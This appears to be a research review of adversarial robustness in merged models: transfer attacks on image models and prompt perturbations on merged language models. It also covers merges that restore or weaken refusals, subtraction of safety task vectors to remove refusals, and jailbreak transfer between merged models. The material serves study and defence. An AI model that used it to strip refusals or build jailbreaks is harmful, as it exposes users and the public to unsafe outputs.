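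Random noise has a different problem. It pushes pixels in random directions that mostly cancel out, while an adversarial perturbation pushes many pixels in a coordinated way. SND is meant to defend against query-based attacks such as Square Attack, not transfer attacks. A query-based attacker relies on small differences between the model's scores, which noise can hide. Testing SND against transfer attacks therefore doesn't settle whether an owner should use it.

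Using car images made the test especially hard for the filters. Cars were the easiest images to attack from the pretrained model, and attacks built on the car component almost always worked. A weak filter could weaken such an attack considerably without changing its success rate much. Testing the filters on traffic signs, or with a budget of 4/255, would be more informative. However, the attacker didn't account for the filters. An attacker who knew about them could apply them while building the examples, and would probably do better.

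Gangwal and Sharma's claim that merging rules out adversarial training may also be too strong. FARE needs no labels, and the threat model already assumes the owner has some unlabelled images, which AdaMerging and representation surgery use. In principle, an owner could merge ordinary components and then train the merged model to keep its features for attacked images close to its own features for unaltered ones. Robustness would then no longer depend on having robust components. The main obstacles would be the training time, which was about 50 hours on four processors for ViT-L/14, and the likely loss of accuracy.

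### Does accuracy conflict with low transferability?

Gangwal and Sharma also suggest changing the merge itself. The owner would add a penalty to the merging objective, so that the chosen coefficients keep the loss low on every task and also make transfer attacks less successful. One way to write this is

minimise over the coefficients: average task loss + μ × success of transfer attacks

A larger μ would give up more accuracy for more protection. The idea comes from research on multitask learning, in which giving tasks different weights during training improved robustness, but the idea was not tested on merged models.

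An owner could estimate the penalty without outside help, since they have the pretrained model and all the components and can build the same attacks as the attacker. But adjusting coefficients may not help much against a strong attacker. The four basic merging methods use quite different coefficients, yet the average success rates of NI-FGSM attacks against them differ by less than two points when the attacker has the right component. The range is about 12 points when the attacker has only the pretrained model, so the penalty could have a larger effect there.

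Gangwal and Sharma doubt that any such method can fully succeed. They conjecture that the aims of merging and low transferability "may fundamentally be at odds with each other". They point to the target's accuracy and its similarity to the surrogate, which they also used to explain why stronger merging methods are more exposed.

The conjecture is plausible when the attacker has one of the component models. A merged model becomes more accurate by behaving more like its components, and if they are fragile, it picks up their weaknesses too. This happened on a small scale with surgery.

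The paper's results contradict this claim when the attacker has only the pretrained model. In that case, the separate components and the merges with surgery are more accurate and harder to fool than plain merges, probably because they have moved further from CLIP.

Using robust components would remove the main reason for the conflict, because a merged model could resemble them without sharing the same fragility. There would still be a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training gave 82.64% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, while adversarial training gave 76.88%. Adversarial training causes this loss with or without merging, and the mixtures described above only let an owner choose how much of it to accept.

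### Robust models as surrogates

Publishing robust components can also help attackers. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa found that adversarially trained models make better surrogates for transfer attacks than ordinary models do.

They used adversarial training on 36 network designs and compared the results with ordinary versions of the same designs. For the transfer tests, the surrogates were four small networks, each in an ordinary and a robust version, and the targets were eight larger networks, also in both versions. They built adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255. The attack, called MIG, adds up gradients over a series of copies of the image that brighten from black to normal, which helps the examples transfer between designs. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a more successful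 attack:

| Surrogate | Robust targets (%) | Ordinary targets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16 | 26.58 |
| Ordinary | 48.09 | 32.88 |

Robust models answered correctly nearly half the time under attacks built on ordinary models, but only 13% of the time under attacks built on robust ones. Attacks built on robust models were also more successful against ordinary models, but only by about six percentage points. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to rely on similar features, which gives them a common weakness. The effect appeared in both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

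They tested no merged models, but their findings likely apply to merging too. If an owner builds a merge from public robust components, an attacker can download one of them and use it as a robust surrogate that also shares weights with the target. Testing the merge with attacks crafted on ordinary CLIP would make it look much safer than it is.

White-box tests give a better idea of the risk. CARE's robust accuracy of 47.1% on ImageNet was measured against attacks with full access to its weights, so an attacker with any surrogate should find it hard to push accuracy much lower at the same budget of 4/255. Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large, and a model trained for small perturbations has no such assurance at that size. Published surrogates are therefore most dangerous to a merge of robust components when perturbations are larger than those used in training.

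Keeping the components private would protect a robust merge less than an ordinary one. None of the robust targets in this experiment was merged or fine-tuned from the surrogate whose adversarial examples fooled it, and the networks differed in size and often in design. An attacker may need only a public robust model, and Awad and colleagues have released all of theirs.

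## Do the same results hold for merged language models?

The same results hold only in part for merged language models, and the evidence is thinner. Small changes to a prompt severely degrade some merged models and barely affect others, but the main study of this never attacked the unmerged components, so it can't show whether merging made the models more or less robust. Whether a merged chat model refuses harmful requests depends largely on which models were merged. Merging a fine-tuned model with the safer model it came from can restore refusals, while merging in a model without safety training weakens them.

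### What counts as an attack on a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can swap, add or delete tokens but can't change one slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter. They may be able to use a gradient to choose which swaps to try, but they can't take a small step along it as FGSM does. Text also has no natural counterpart to a perturbation budget of 16/255. Researchers may limit the number of words that change or require the meaning to stay the same, so their success rates are hard to compare with those for images.

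"Attack" also has two meanings in this literature. In one, the attacker alters some text so that the model mislabels it, such as calling a positive film review negative. This is the closer match to an adversarial image. In the other, someone makes a harmful request, and the attack succeeds if the model helps. The request may be direct or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training. Refusing direct requests is much easier than resisting jailbreaks.

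### Altered prompts

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *Mixup Model Merge*, measured wrong labels. They took three models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-13b, one each for following instructions, mathematics and writing code, and merged them in pairs by task arithmetic. The merged models then did two classification tasks: SST2, the film-review task, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. Two of the attacks on the prompts were:

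- DeepWordBug, which adds, deletes or replaces characters in three words, much like typing errors;
- StressTest, which adds irrelevant sentences to the end.

The study reports a performance drop rate, the share of the original score that the attack destroys:

drop rate = (score before attack − score under attack) / score before attack

A fall from 80% to 60% is therefore a drop rate of 25%.

Zhou, Chang and Wu also tested a merging method of their own. Ordinary task arithmetic multiplies both task vectors by the same coefficient. Their method draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and divides the weight between the two task vectors:

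θ_merged = θ₀ + λτ₁ + (1 − λ)τ₂

These are the results for both methods. The SST2 scores are accuracies, and the CoLA scores are correlations with the right answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Attack | Components | Ordinary merge: before → after | Drop (%) | Random mixing: before → after | Drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DeepWordBug | Instructions, maths | 92.8 → 90.4 | 2.6 | 91.3 → 87.8 | 3.8 |
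| SST2 | DeepWordBug | Maths, code | 57.7 → 50.9 | 11.7 | 78.2 → 49.2 | 37.1 |
| SST2 | DeepWordBug | Instructions, code | 10.6 → 0.1 | 98.9 | 73.2 → 1.7 | 97.6 |
| SST2 | StressTest | Instructions, maths | 92.8 → 65.8 | 29.0 | 91.3 → 59.8 | 34.5 |
| SST2 | StressTest | Maths, code | 57.7 → 35.2 | 39.0 | 86.2 → 55.4 | 35.8 |
| SST2 | StressTest | Instructions, code | 10.6 → 6.5 | 38.0 | 73.2 → 67.6 | 7.7 |
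| CoLA | DeepWordBug | Instructions, maths | 79.2 → 75.3 | 5.0 | 80.5 → 79.7 | 1.1 |
| CoLA | DeepWordBug | Maths, code | 72.9 → 31.4 | 57.0 | 74.0 → 30.4 | 58.9 |
| CoLA | DeepWordBug | Instructions, code | 74.2 → 67.7 | 8.8 | 73.9 → 65.7 | 11.1 |
| CoLA | StressTest | Instructions, maths | 79.2 → 72.2 | 8.8 | 80.5 → 76.9 | 4.5 |
| CoLA | StressTest | Maths, code | 45.5 → 0.7 | 98.5 | 71.7 → 67.1 | 6.4 |
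| CoLA | StressTest | Instructions, code | 74.2 → 39.0 | 47.4 | 74.8 → 51.1 | 31.7 |

Robustness varies widely depending on which two models are merged. The ordinary merge of the instruction and maths models never lost more than 29% of its score. The merge of the instruction and code models lost almost all of its score to a few typing errors on SST2, but only 8.8% on CoLA.

Zhou, Chang and Wu conclude that random mixing makes merged models more robust. Random mixing lowered the drop rate in five of the six StressTest comparisons, the ones they discuss in their main text, but raised it in four of the six DeepWordBug comparisons. Results were also mixed for a third attack, which replaces words with synonyms. For the maths and code merge, random mixing cut the drop rate from 13.9% to 4.1% on SST2 but raised it from 13.5% to 17.3% on CoLA.

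The drop rate can also mislead by making a more accurate model look more fragile. On SST2, typing errors reduced the maths and code merge's score by 11.7% without random mixing and 37.1% with it. SST2 has only two labels, so guessing gets about half the answers right. The ordinary merge was barely better than guessing before the attack, while the version with random mixing was much more accurate. Under attack, both were close to 50%, so the more accurate version had the larger drop. The relative transfer rate had a similar flaw, since it also depended heavily on its denominator.

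The results for the merge of the instruction and code models are even harder to interpret. Its accuracy on a two-way question is 10.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because the model often failed to give either label. If so, its drop rate is a poor measure of robustness.

The scores before the attacks are unstable too. The ordinary maths and code merge had a pre-attack CoLA score of 72.9 in the DeepWordBug test and 45.5 in the StressTest one. The two tests may have started from differently worded prompts. If wording alone can change a score by 27 points, these results are a weak basis for ranking merges.

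It's not clear why random mixing helps when it does. Zhou, Chang and Wu suggest that it gives smoother decision boundaries, but they didn't measure the boundaries. It may just be a way to find better coefficients. For ordinary merging, they searched for each task vector's coefficient between 0.5 and 1, so the two coefficients add up to between 1 and 2, whereas the random ones always add up to 1. They also say that random mixing may take several attempts to produce a good merge, as one would expect from a random search.

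The study can't show whether merging made the separate components more or less robust, because it reports no results for them under attack. Nguyen and Le's text classifiers give better evidence. Under attack, their average of two whole models scored between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on adversarial text, so merging gave a compromise and no extra robustness.

### A merge that restores refusals

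Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers call such models aligned. Fine-tuning an aligned model for a new job can weaken its refusals even if the new training data is harmless. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested a simple repair, which is to merge the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from:

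θ_merged = (1 − λ)θ_aligned + λθ_fine-tuned

This is task arithmetic with a single task vector and a coefficient below 1, so it keeps only part of the change from fine-tuning. It needs no safety data or further training.

They fine-tuned three aligned models for four jobs: reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They then gave each model harmful requests directly, with no jailbreak, and used a separate classifier to judge whether the responses were harmful. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests:

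| Job | Llama-3-8B: fine-tuned (%) | Llama-3-8B: merged (%) | Gemma-2-2B: fine-tuned (%) | Gemma-2-2B: merged (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: fine-tuned (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 6.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| Medical questions | 38.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| Code | 11.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Tools | 3.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

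Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.2% for Llama, 0% for Gemma and 9.1% for Qwen.

The medical version of Llama improved most. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, merging cut its rate from 30.1% to 0.3%. Most of the other effects were small because fine-tuning had done little damage. Across the 12 combinations in the table, the median fall was about 1.2 percentage points, and the rate rose slightly in two. The merged models also remained useful, doing better than the fine-tuned ones at nine of the 12 jobs and only marginally worse at the other three.

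The medical Llama model's safety varied widely with the merging method. It gave harmful responses to 4.1% of the HEx-PHI requests after plain interpolation, but to about 24% after either SLERP or DARE. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights, while DARE randomly drops some of the changes from fine-tuning and enlarges the rest. But Farn and colleagues chose λ for each method by task performance, without looking at safety. The methods may therefore have ended up with different shares of the aligned model, which could explain the gap.

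### Why other merges weaken refusals

Other research found that merging can be harmful. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* cites *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) as showing that a misaligned component can pass its unsafe behaviour to the merged model.

Merging with a model that never had safety training has a similar effect. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merges of two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own base model, whose share ranged from 10% to 90%. On ToxiGen, a test of whether a model writes toxic text, safety scores fell as the base model's share grew, then settled near the base models' own level, at roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. Merging seems to have changed how the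 models behaved without giving them new dangerous knowledge.

Both results fit the earlier picture of merging as dilution, in which a merge weakens whatever the components don't share. In Farn and colleagues' experiment, both models had been through the same safety training but fine-tuning had damaged only one, so merging diluted the damage. When a component is misaligned or has no safety training, merging dilutes the refusals instead, because the components don't share them. Merging can also dilute a backdoor that only one model contains, as Arora and colleagues found.

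A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the proportions matter. Suppose that for a harmful request, an aligned model scores refusing 6 points above helping, and an unaligned model scores helping 4 points above refusing. If merging averages their scores, and the unaligned model has a share λ, refusing leads by

6(1 − λ) − 4λ = 6 − 10λ

The merged model refuses when λ is below 0.6. At λ = 0.3, refusing leads helping by 3 points, and at λ = 0.7, helping leads by 1. Whether a single bad component stops the merged model from refusing therefore depends on the component's share and on how strongly it favours helping.

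*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* offers a more reassuring interpretation, arguing that merging an aligned model with its base model adds no new risk because the base model is already public and the merge must be at least as safe as the base. The measurements are consistent with this, but weight averaging doesn't guarantee it. The paper also compares the merge with the base model, whereas an owner who would otherwise run the aligned chat model still ends up with a less safe model. Gangwal and Sharma's poster had the same problem because it compared merged models with the surrogate instead of with the components they would replace.

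### Merges designed to keep refusals

Newer methods are designed to control which changes enter the merge. *SafeMERGE* (2025; Findings of ACL 2026) merges a fine-tuned model with an aligned one only at the layers that fine-tuning has moved away from safe behaviour. Djuhera and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning for school mathematics and medical questions. They report fewer harmful outputs than with the other defences they tried, with little loss of performance on either task.

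*AlignMerge* (2025) limits how far a merged model can move from a safety expert, a component model that is good at refusing. In its examples, plain merges sometimes gave technical hints in response to harmful requests and also did worse on ordinary tasks. The constrained merges stayed closer to the expert without copying its worst behaviors, such as refusing to discuss protests at all.

A model can score well on refusal tests by refusing too much. Testing a merged model only on harmful requests would miss this, so the tests should also include harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

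People can also use task arithmetic to remove refusals deliberately. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that subtracting the task vector from safety training can turn a safe model back into an unaligned one. It also warns that cautious merging may not fix a safety problem, while subtracting too much of an unwanted behaviour often makes a model less fluent and less capable.

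### Jailbreaks

Good results on direct requests don't show that a merged model resists jailbreaks. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks and suggest them for future work. In the invented example, an even merge of the aligned and unaligned models still refuses direct requests, but refusing leads helping by only 1 point, down from 6 in the aligned model. A jailbreak that adds 2 points to helping would therefore fail against the aligned model and succeed against the merge.

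Choosing components carefully may not solve this, because safety training can leave weaknesses from pretraining in place, and merging doesn't reduce a weakness that every component shares. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, jailbreaks transferred between merged models built from the same pretrained model, even though every component was aligned.
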